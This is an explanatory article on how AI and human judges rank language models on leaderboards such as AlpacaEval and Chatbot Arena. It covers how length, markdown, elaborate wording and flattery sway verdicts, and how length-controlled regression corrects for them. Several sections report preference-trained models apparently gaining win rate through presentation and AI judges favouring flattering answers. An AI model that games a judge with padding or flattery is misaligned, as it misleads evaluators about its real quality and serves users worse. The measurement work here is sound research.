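# Leaderboard win rates inflated by length and formatting, and what they show about training gains

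## How judge-scored leaderboards turn preferences into rankings

A judge-scored leaderboard ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of other models. The judge may be a person who votes or another language model instructed to pick the better of two answers. In 2024, researchers began to correct some of the best-known leaderboards for answer length and formatting. Some models fell many places and others rose, which suggested that part of the apparent progress had come from presentation.

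Suppose someone asks two models how long to soft-boil an egg. One says in a single sentence to boil it for six and a half minutes and then put it in cold water. The other gives the same time in 250 words under four headings, with the number in bold, a list of equipment, and a remark that an egg straight from the fridge needs a little longer. The judge picks the long answer. It may have done so for the content, because of the remark about the fridge, or because the bold type made the number quicker to find. Or it may favour answers that look thorough, and would have picked the long one even without the remark. A record of which answer won doesn't show which of these reasons applied, even across a thousand verdicts.

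### AI judges and human voters

AI judges are used mostly because human raters are slow and expensive, and few of the questions people ask chatbots have a reference answer that a program could check. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths, and each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The AI judge either compares two answers or grades a single one. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

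*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed baseline. Both models answer the same 805 instructions, which the designers chose to resemble what users typed into an early web demo, and an AI judge compares each pair of answers in random order. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, and the judge was also built on it. The designers had randomised the order from the start but did not correct for length or style, because the human raters in their data shared the AI judge's preferences on both. That choice was defensible for a tool meant to help develop one model, but it became a weakness once AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard that other developers could optimise for.

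Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. It keeps the fixed opponent but uses harder questions. They started with 200,000 prompts from real users, sorted them into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and kept 500. The AI judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges every pair in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 judgments against the baseline, GPT-4-0314. Evaluating each model cost about $20.

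Those 200,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, where the judges are human. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to the launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site gathered 4,700 votes on nine models in its first week or so. By January 2024, it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues' *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The site moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence as one reason for the move. The site was called LMArena for a time and has been called Arena since January 2026.

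A preference for long answers on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard comes from the AI judge. On Arena it comes from the people who vote, so it isn't direct evidence of what any AI judge prefers.

Researchers check AI-judged leaderboards against human votes. Li and colleagues compared the order of 20 models on Arena-Hard-Auto with their order on Chatbot Arena and found a rank correlation of 93.2%. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and concede that internet users may focus more on surface features than on qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. A high correlation is good evidence that an AI judge approximates the voters, but it can't show that either looks past presentation, because a bias they share would also raise the correlation.

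### From verdicts to scores

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer to its opponent's. In AlpacaEval, the AI judge instead returns the probability that it prefers the model's answer in each pair, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. A model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 on two instructions has a win rate of 65%, whereas a plain count of wins would give 50%. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if A scores 70% against B, then B scores 30% against A.

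Effects on win rates are hard to add up because a win rate has to stay between 0% and 100%. Statisticians therefore convert win rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% win rate means odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0, 75% means 3 to 1 and 1.10 (with natural logarithms), and 90% means 9 to 1 and 2.20. If a habit of adding headings multiplied a model's odds of winning by 1.5, a 50% win rate would rise to 60%, but a 90% win rate would rise only to about 93%. Both gains are 0.41 in log-odds, so regressions that separate the effects of model and style add them on that scale.

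A win rate also depends on the opponent. On Chatbot Arena the opponents vary from vote to vote, so the site needs a way to combine wins over strong models with wins over weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gives each model one strength number s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

The log-odds that A beats B are s_A − s_B, the difference between their strengths. Logistic regression estimates these strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Because only the differences matter, one model's strength can be set to zero and the others measured relative to it.

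Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying them by about 174 and adding a constant. On that scale, a 400-point gap means the higher-rated model has 10 to 1 odds, or a 91% chance, of winning. Its chance is about 76% with a 200-point gap and about 64% with a 100-point gap.

A simple calculation can test the assumption that one number per model is enough. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues published, people preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the older GPT-4-0613 in 68% of battles, and GPT-4-0613 to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, in 59%. Those are odds of 2.13 and 1.44. Multiplying them gives 3.06, which predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mixtral 75% of the time, matching the observed rate. Other results fit less well. GPT-4-0613 was level with Mistral Medium, and Mistral Medium beat Llama 2 70B in 69% of battles, yet GPT-4-0613 beat Llama 2 70B in only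 62%. But the 69% is based on 45 battles, so chance could easily account for the gap.

For its first months, Chatbot Arena used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates a rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve or decline, but most language models stay the same after release. In December 2023, LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, in which the order of the votes makes no difference and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena's *FAQ* still names Bradley-Terry as the ranking method and adds that only votes on anonymous models count. It lists the ease of including extra features, such as those for style, as one of the method's advantages.

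Ranks exaggerate small differences in score. In a sample ranking of 2025 models in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the open-source code behind its leaderboard, the fourth model has 1,079 points and the tenth has 1,061. By the formula, voters would prefer the fourth to the tenth about 52.6% of the time. A model in that range could lose six places from a score change that few users would notice. For this reason, Arena now reports a "rank spread" beside each position, which gives the best and worst ranks that the statistical uncertainty allows.

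### Training on preferences

Preferences between answers are used to train models as well as rank them. Preference optimization is any training that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer of a pair. The developer has a model write two or more answers to a prompt, collects a preference between them, and adjusts the model's weights slightly toward the winner, repeating this over many thousands of prompts. One common method first uses the preferences to train a separate network called a reward model. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that a reward model scores each answer independently, whereas a pairwise AI judge looks at both together. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Other methods skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In AI-feedback training,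 the preferences or scores come from another model instead of from people.

*FairJudge* (2026) describes AI judging as a practical method both for evaluating models and for aligning them to preferences, so the training judge and the leaderboard judge can easily be related models, or the same one. Suppose the training judge slightly prefers answers with headings. When two answers are otherwise equal, the one with headings wins a little more often, and the model learns to write headings along with whatever else the judge rewarded. A leaderboard judge with the same preference then rewards the headings again. If the training also made the answers more accurate, both judges may well have rewarded that too. A good score from a related judge would therefore be expected whether or not accuracy improved.

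Evidence is mixed on how strongly judges favour models from their own family. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They had too little data to be sure the bias was real. Li and colleagues found that GPT models ranked slightly higher, and Claude models lower, under a GPT-4 Turbo judge than among human voters. But when Dubois and colleagues had three AI judges from different companies rank the same five models, all three produced the same order, and Claude 3 Opus placed GPT-4 Turbo above itself. Those five models were mostly far apart in strength, however, and a modest bias would first change the order of models that are nearly equal.

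Human votes can also shape models, whether or not the models are trained on them. Arena lets companies test unreleased variants on the site under codenames, and says that voters' reactions can influence which variants go forward. Choosing among variants by vote favours whatever voters like, including presentation.

### What a high win rate can reflect

Ideally, an answer wins on content because it is more accurate, more complete or closer to what the user wanted. Better presentation can also be a legitimate reason to win. Someone who is cooking, for example, can follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph with the same facts. Style exploitation is gaining score by changing presentation that the judge rewards, without a matching improvement in content or any benefit to the reader. The term doesn't imply intent, since a developer who has never thought about formatting can end up with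 a model that does this if the preferences in the training data favor that presentation.

Counting bold words can't show whether formatting makes a particular answer more useful. A numbered list that helps a cook follow a recipe would be inappropriate in a letter of condolence. An AI judge has no practical need for headings, so its preference for them is at best a guess about what people would find useful, whereas a human voter's preference may be direct evidence that the headings helped. In their conference slides on the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". By that standard, a voter who enjoys tidy formatting has made no mistake, but the same vote could mislead someone who wants to know which model is more capable.

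### Holding a feature fixed

Researchers try to separate these explanations by estimating how often a model would win if some feature of the answers, such as length, did not differ. In an invented example, model L beats model S in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. L's answer is much longer in 800 of them, and L wins 520 of these, or 65%. In the other 200, the answers are about equally long, and L wins only 80, or 40%. S therefore looks stronger when the answers are about equally long, even though L wins more often overall.

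A regression can hold length fixed without discarding four fifths of the data. It uses all 1,000 comparisons to estimate how much the difference between the models and the difference in length each contribute to the log-odds. Holding length fixed then means setting the length difference to zero, which gives a predicted win rate at equal length. Length control on AlpacaEval and style control on Arena are both regressions of this type, with different formulas. The raw ranking is the order of models before such a correction, and the adjusted ranking is the order after it. A rank reversal is a pair of models, like L and S, that changes places between the two rankings.

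Whether the corrected figure is better depends on why the feature is associated with the verdict. Suppose pupils who have a private tutor get better marks. Tutoring may lead them to practise more, which raises their marks. Practice is then a mediator, because it lies on the path from tutoring to marks. Family income is a confounder, because it influences both tutoring and marks by paying for the tutor and for a quiet room to study in. It would therefore create an association between them even if tutors were useless. An estimate of the effect of tutoring should hold income fixed but not practice, because holding practice fixed would remove part of that effect.

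In December 2023, during Chatbot Arena's first year, LMSYS found the March version of GPT-4 rated at 1,201 and the June version at 1,152, a surprising drop for an update. The March version had been off the site since 27 June, when OpenAI's service switched to the June version, so the two ratings came from partly different voters, prompts and opponents. Any of these differences could have produced the gap. LMSYS brought the March version back to compare the two directly, and after about 1,000 new votes the March version was still doing well.

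Length is hard to classify as a mediator or a confounder. A model writes long answers and the judge likes long answers, so length lies on the path from model to verdict. Dubois and colleagues build their method on this view. They call length an undesirable mediator and try to estimate the model's direct effect without it. In the same paper they also call length a confounder. This is partly justified, because a thorough answer tends to be both longer and better, so thoroughness confounds the relation between length and the verdict. If a model's long answers win because they are thorough, the regression attributes part of the effect of their content to length.

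## How far presentation moves a judge when the content stays the same

Researchers can separate length from thoroughness by rewriting an answer to change its length, formatting or tone while keeping its facts, then showing a judge both versions. If the content stays the same and the judge picks one version far more than half the time, presentation must be the reason. In practice, rewriting often changes the content a little.

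### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

An early experiment, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023), varied both content and presentation to see which mattered more to judges. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. The answers were of six kinds, each written in about 100 words and in about 50. One kind was correct, and three others contained one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The remaining two had correct facts but the spelling of an advanced learner of English or the grammar of an intermediate one. The major errors were obvious, as in an answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

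The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji used the verdicts to calculate an Elo rating for each kind of answer, with every rating starting at 1,000.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
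| Three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

By these ratings, GPT-4 would choose the long answer with three minor errors over the short correct one about 65% of the time. Both AI judges also rated the answer with major factual errors above the one with bad grammar. The experts rated the ungrammatical answer higher by more than 200 points, but they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rough. Crowd workers hardly distinguished between the flawed answers, rating the one with major errors level with the ungrammatical one and slightly above the short correct one.

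The result for length is less damning than it looks, because the prompt told the AI judges to consider the level of detail, and 100 words have room for more advice than 50. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers at 1,158, the long answers with three minor errors at 993, and the long answers with three major errors at 794. So GPT-4 could detect many of the errors, but gave them too little weight in an overall verdict. Asking about accuracy alone did not help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. Wu and Aji published the work at the COLING conference in January 2025, when both AI judges were already old models.

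### Elaboration and padding

In more recent experiments, reported in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, pairs of answers with equal content. It chose the more elaborate answer in 100% of the pairs that differed in length, and the version in markdown (a simple code for headings, bold type and lists) in 100% of the pairs that differed in format. But it penalised extra length that was obvious filler.

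In the main test, elaboration meant following each statement with a clause that sounded authoritative but carried no information. In the boiled egg example, "six and a half minutes" might be followed by "in line with well-established culinary practice". Padding might instead repeat the time in three separate sentences, which is no more useful to the cook and looks less knowledgeable.

A score of 100% shows which way a judge's preference runs but little about how much accuracy the judge would give up for it, because even a slight preference can decide every verdict when nothing else separates two answers. To measure that tradeoff, Xu and colleagues had judges compare answers that also differed in accuracy. They assembled sets of 30 overviews of the Moon, each overview made of six statements from a bank of true and false ones. About half of the overviews in a set received the authoritative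 clauses, regardless of accuracy, and exactly five contained no false statement. The judge saw every pair in both orders and had to say which answer was more accurate and complete.

A competent judge with no bias toward elaborate writing should rank the five correct overviews at the top. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, placed only half of them in its top five, and GPT-4o-mini placed 56%. More comparisons did not help, because the judges repeated the same mistake. Seven of the fifteen judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked all five at the top.

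Xu and colleagues then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for elaboration. A positive coefficient means that the clauses raised an answer's log-odds of winning. The coefficients ranged from +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B to −0.98 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Five of the cheaper judges had values between +0.98 and +1.78, and another eight, most of them stronger models, had values between +0.05 and +0.63. Besides DeepSeek-Coder, only Claude Haiku 4.5 had a negative value, at −0.50. DeepSeek-Coder placed 12% of the correct overviews in its top five, less than the 17% expected from random picking, so its preference for terse answers is weak evidence about judges that anyone would use.

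These coefficients are useful for comparing one judge with another, but their absolute size depends on an assumption, because verdicts alone can't separate an answer's quality from a fixed trait such as elaboration. The samples are also small for some of the strongest models, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 come from a single set of overviews each. A perfect result means only that any preference the judge had for elaboration was too weak to outweigh a false statement. The judge might still favour the more elaborate of two equally accurate answers.

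*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each with a base answer and an expanded version meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The judge could pick either answer or call a tie.

The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties count toward neither share. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, meaning it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one across the 50 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer at −0.12.

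Claude's score amounts to a difference of six pairs. If a judge rarely calls a tie, the margin of error on 50 pairs is about ±0.27, so Claude may have had no preference, and the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash could also be due to chance. The gap between Llama and Claude is too large to be due to chance. In 16 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, so in those 16 a verdict for the longer answer was a verdict for the original.

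A score near zero or below could also come from a judge that penalizes long answers of any kind. To check for this, Soumik took 25 full answers, averaging 485 words, and cut a copy of each at a sentence boundary to roughly 40% of its length. Every judge chose the longer, more complete answer in at least 88% of pairs, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in at least 96%. Those two therefore gave credit for more complete content but not for elaboration. The check can't clear Llama or the Gemini models of length bias, because a judge that only counted words would also pass it.

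The direction of the preference also depended on the instructions. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score on the expansion pairs rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A prompt that added a scoring rubric, run in both orders, produced +0.28 and +0.14. GPT-4o can therefore be called neutral on length only for a particular prompt. One possible reason for the shift is that a judge asked to list the merits of each answer lists more for the longer one.

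### Lists, bold type and tone

Formatting is easier than length to change without touching the content, because a researcher can delete it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) paired answers that contained a particular feature with copies that had only that feature removed. They used answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, made 200 pairs for each of six features, and counted a tie as half a win.

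GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, an affirmative tone 88.75%, links 87.25%, emoji 86.75%, exclamation marks 80.5% and a list 75.75%. A judge indifferent to these features would choose each version about 50% of the time. The link result is open to question because links, unlike bold type, arguably add content by telling the reader where to check a claim. AlpacaEval's 2024 judge was built on the same model, so such preferences could directly affect its rankings.

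Zhang and colleagues ran the same pairs through six models trained to score or compare answers, most of them reward models. The rates varied far more among these models, from 37.5% to 99.25% for bold type and from 15% to 97.25% for emoji. One of the six, OffsetBias, was made by retraining another of them on data meant to remove several known biases. Its rate for bold type was lower than its predecessor's (77.5% against 95.5%), but its rate for lists was higher (84% against 68.5%), so retraining against some biases evidently did not prevent another from increasing.

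A judge's preferences for length and formatting don't have to go together. Soumik also compared markdown with plain prose, using 50 pairs of answers with the same content, each judged in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 for markdown, even though it leaned toward shorter answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72 and Llama 3.3-70B +0.40, while GPT-4o scored only +0.10. Preferences also varied by subject. Claude picked the markdown version of every maths and factual answer but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose by 0.45. This makes some sense, since headings suit a worked calculation better than a short story. The figures for each subject are rough, though, because each is based on ten questions.

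Confident or grandiose wording is harder to isolate. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took research ideas from 600 conference papers and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write variants of each. Five variants changed only the style, making the description more verbose, visionary or confident, or emphasizing the idea's novelty or applications. Other variants changed the substance by stripping the idea of content, introducing a logical flaw or adding real detail.

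AI judges gave the stronger version of an idea a higher score in only 50.4% of the pairs that differed in substance. When a substantial idea in plain wording was paired with a weak one in persuasive wording, the substantial idea scored higher 55.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures in both tests, so 50.4% is not quite the same as guessing. The study's style index, which averaged 0.566, measures how far a change of style moves a score in either direction. It therefore can't show that overconfident wording raises scores, and random variation between two readings of an idea would also increase it.

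Ji and colleagues then trained a separate module to give the judge information about each text's styling. The plain but substantial ideas now won 89.9% of the time, although the style index fell only to 0.501. As with GPT-4 in the 2023 accuracy test, the judge was better at recognising substance than its ordinary verdicts suggested.

### People and AI judges on the same pairs

An AI judge that favours lists may share that preference with human readers. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers GPT-4 preferred contained more emoji and links, and that human voters on Chatbot Arena did not show the same preference. But that comparison used whatever answers people had voted on, which differed in content as well as format. A fairer test gives human and AI judges the same controlled pairs of answers.

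Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the markdown pairs without knowing which side each version would appear on, and chose the one they would rather read and use. They chose markdown an average of 57% of the time (63% for one reader and 50% for the other). On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 73%. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the two readers. The readers agreed on only 53% of pairs, which suggests they had little preference between the versions. Two people, one of them the study's author, can't establish what readers in general want, but other readers would have to be very different from these two to choose markdown as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

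A larger comparison, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), covers length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrote each exaggerated version back into a plain one. These two versions formed a pair. Because GPT-4o had written both, any traces of its rewriting would not favour either one. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same kind of pair.

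Flattery produced one of the clearest differences between the AI judges and people. The questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and the exaggerated answer agreed with the user more warmly. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. Reward models were much closer to people on flattery. They also disagreed with the human majority on lists in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked the lists too.

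The reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, in over 50% of cases. The AI judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because when people are evenly split, as they were on flattery, the majority of three votes is partly luck, and even an ideal judge would often disagree with it.

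The rewriting also isolated presentation less well than deleting bold type did, because it changed the content. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the plain answer to a question about exercise says that it improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. A judge who prefers the long version may be responding to those details, which would be a reasonable basis for the preference. The vague rewrites removed specific content. One of them replaced an explanation of how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes with a list of general benefits, so preferring it was a mistake about substance and not purely an effect of style.

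### What "verbosity bias" describes

Length bias is better described as a preference for apparent substance, meaning the detail, structure, technical vocabulary and wide coverage that usually accompany a careful answer. GPT-4o-mini rewarded elaboration but penalised filler of similar length. The vague answers that AI judges preferred mentioned many benefits without explaining any of them. Longer answers tend to have more of all these features, so a preference for the features often looks like a preference for length.

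A preference for longer answers can be a reasonable guide in ordinary pairs of answers. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs for which people have recorded the correct choice. In LLMBar's natural pairs, the judge picked the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was correct 56% of the time. LLMBar also contains pairs designed so that the worse answer looks better. In one group of these, the longer answer was correct only 13% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini still chose it 40% of the time. The judge had relied on length, which stops being a useful guide when someone makes an answer longer without making it better.

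No single correction for length would suit every judge. Llama 3.3-70B favoured expanded answers but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, GPT-4o's preference changed with its instructions, and human readers favoured markdown and flattery less than most AI judges did. Word count is also a crude measure of what judges reward, because it doesn't distinguish filler, which GPT-4o-mini penalised, from authoritative-sounding clauses, which GPT-4o-mini rewarded.

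## Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's designers based their correction on length, which may be a crude measure of what judges reward but can be counted by a program in any answer. According to the tool's documentation, PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the length-controlled win rate became the leaderboard's default score on 12 March 2024, about ten weeks after GPT-4 Turbo became both baseline and judge. The site still showed the raw win rate beside it.

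Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the AI judge's existing verdicts and use it to predict what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They could therefore rescore every model on the leaderboard without rewriting any answers or paying for new judgments.

### The regression

For each instruction, the regression predicts the log-odds that the judge prefers the answer of model m to that of baseline b:

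log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length. In the instruction term, γ is high for instructions on which the baseline is easy to beat (poetry, for example, if the baseline is weak at it), and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how closely the model's results follow that pattern. Including this term makes the estimates of the other two more precise.

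Tanh is S-shaped and stays between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gives 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and three give 0.995. Dubois and colleagues expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns, so a tenth paragraph would hardly affect the judge even if a second might.

The first regression covers all models at once and estimates γ for each of the 805 instructions. A separate regression for each model then holds those values fixed and estimates the model's θ, φ and ψ from its own 805 verdicts. With 120 models, the two stages together estimate 1,165 parameters from 96,600 verdicts.

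Each model has its own regression, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves earlier scores unchanged. Each model also has its own length coefficient, which depends on how the verdicts differ between instructions where it wrote much more than the baseline and those where it wrote about as much or less. If a model almost always writes more than the baseline, its score at equal length is mostly extrapolated from the regression, because few of its answers are close to the baseline's length.

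The last step is to set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability for each instruction, and average over all 805:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of 1 / (1 + e^−[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ])

As an invented example without the instruction term, suppose a model has a model term of −0.6 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its typical answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. Added to −0.6, it gives log-odds of 0.01 and a raw win rate of about 50%. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.6, so the regression predicts that the model would win only about 35% of comparisons at equal length.

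If the same model had written answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its raw win rate would have been 23%, and its length-controlled win rate would still have been 35%. However long its answers were, its raw win rate could not have passed 55%, because the length term can't exceed 0.8.

The formula also preserves two properties of an ordinary win rate. When the baseline is compared with itself, every term is zero and the win rate is 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their win rates add up to 100%.

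### The same model, brief and detailed

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with the standard prompt, with one that added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with one that asked for answers as concise as possible that still contained all the necessary information. A score that measures the model rather than its verbosity should change little across the three prompts.

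| Model | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Raw: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 | 64.3 | 22.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 9.4 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 21.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 24.6 | 13.7 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 9.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 15.8 |
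| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. After length control, the range was about 10 points, and Mixtral's scores were almost the same under all three prompts. Dubois and colleagues summarise the six models by dividing the spread of scores across prompts by their average. Length control reduced this figure from about 25% to 10%. PyPI's documentation gives about 21% and 6%, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the reduction is large in both cases.

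The correction worked less well for some other models. Claude 2.1's range narrowed only from 15.2 to 12.1 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's widened from 5.4 to 6.2, although it shrank relative to the scores. When prompted for detail, Claude 2.1 scored 30.3% after length control, level with GPT-4-0613 under the standard prompt. Without the request for detail, it was 5 points behind.

Some change in win rate is reasonable, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that introduced Arena-Hard, reports a test that helps separate useful detail from mere length. GPT-3.5 Turbo normally wrote 328 tokens (word fragments) per answer and won 23.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo. When told to be chatty, it wrote 361 tokens and won 23.9%. When told to explain things thoroughly, it wrote 421 tokens and won 29.9%.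 With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the three win rates were 28.0%, 28.5% and 40.8%. The chatty answers were 10% longer than the normal ones but gained less than one percentage point under either judge, while the detailed answers gained 6.7 and 12.8 points. Detailed answers may be more helpful, as LMSYS points out, in which case length control takes away credit they deserved.

### Who rose and who fell

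On the 19 March 2024 leaderboard, the three systems directly behind the baseline in the raw ranking fell to tenth, eleventh and twelfth after length control. They are the last three in this selection from Dubois and colleagues' results, which gives lengths in characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
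| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 1,371 | 22.1 | 35.3 | +7 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |

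Snorkel's long name describes how the system works. Its developers started from a small open model by Mistral and trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. The preferences came from PairRM, a model that compares answers. "Best-of-16" means that the system writes sixteen answers and submits the one that scores highest.

Length control reversed the order of Snorkel and GPT-4-0314. In the raw ranking, Snorkel was second and GPT-4-0314 was twelfth, 12.8 points behind. After length control, GPT-4-0314 was fifth and led Snorkel by 5.3 points. Most of the change came from GPT-4-0314, which gained 13.2 points, while Snorkel lost 4.9.

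Arena-Hard's results support the adjusted order. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo compare Snorkel's model directly with GPT-4-0314 on harder questions, and Snorkel's model scored 20.7%, where 50% would have meant a tie. That score includes no length correction, and Snorkel's answers were again longer, at 564 tokens against 423. The Arena-Hard entry isn't quite the same system as the AlpacaEval one, though, because it didn't pick the best of sixteen answers.

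Dubois and colleagues observe that proprietary models, which often write shorter answers, did much better after length control, and that the biggest losses in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training. They call the results "consistent with the hypothesis" that these models had exploited the judge's length bias, since developers of open models might well have used AlpacaEval as a target.

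That wording is suitably cautious, because developers who never looked at AlpacaEval could have produced the same pattern by training on preferences from another judge that liked long answers. Being open also did not by itself lower a model's rank. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open model with answers of moderate length, rose five places, and the two Samba-CoE entries hardly changed rank, although one of them also picked the best of sixteen answers. A change in rank can also exaggerate the change in score. Guanaco-13B, a small open model near the bottom of the leaderboard, fell twelve places when its win rate went from 3.5% to 3.0%.

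### The baseline's length

The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049 characters per answer, which was longer than most models' answers in early 2024. Length control estimates each model's win rate as if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so it raised the win rates of most leading models and lowered only a few.

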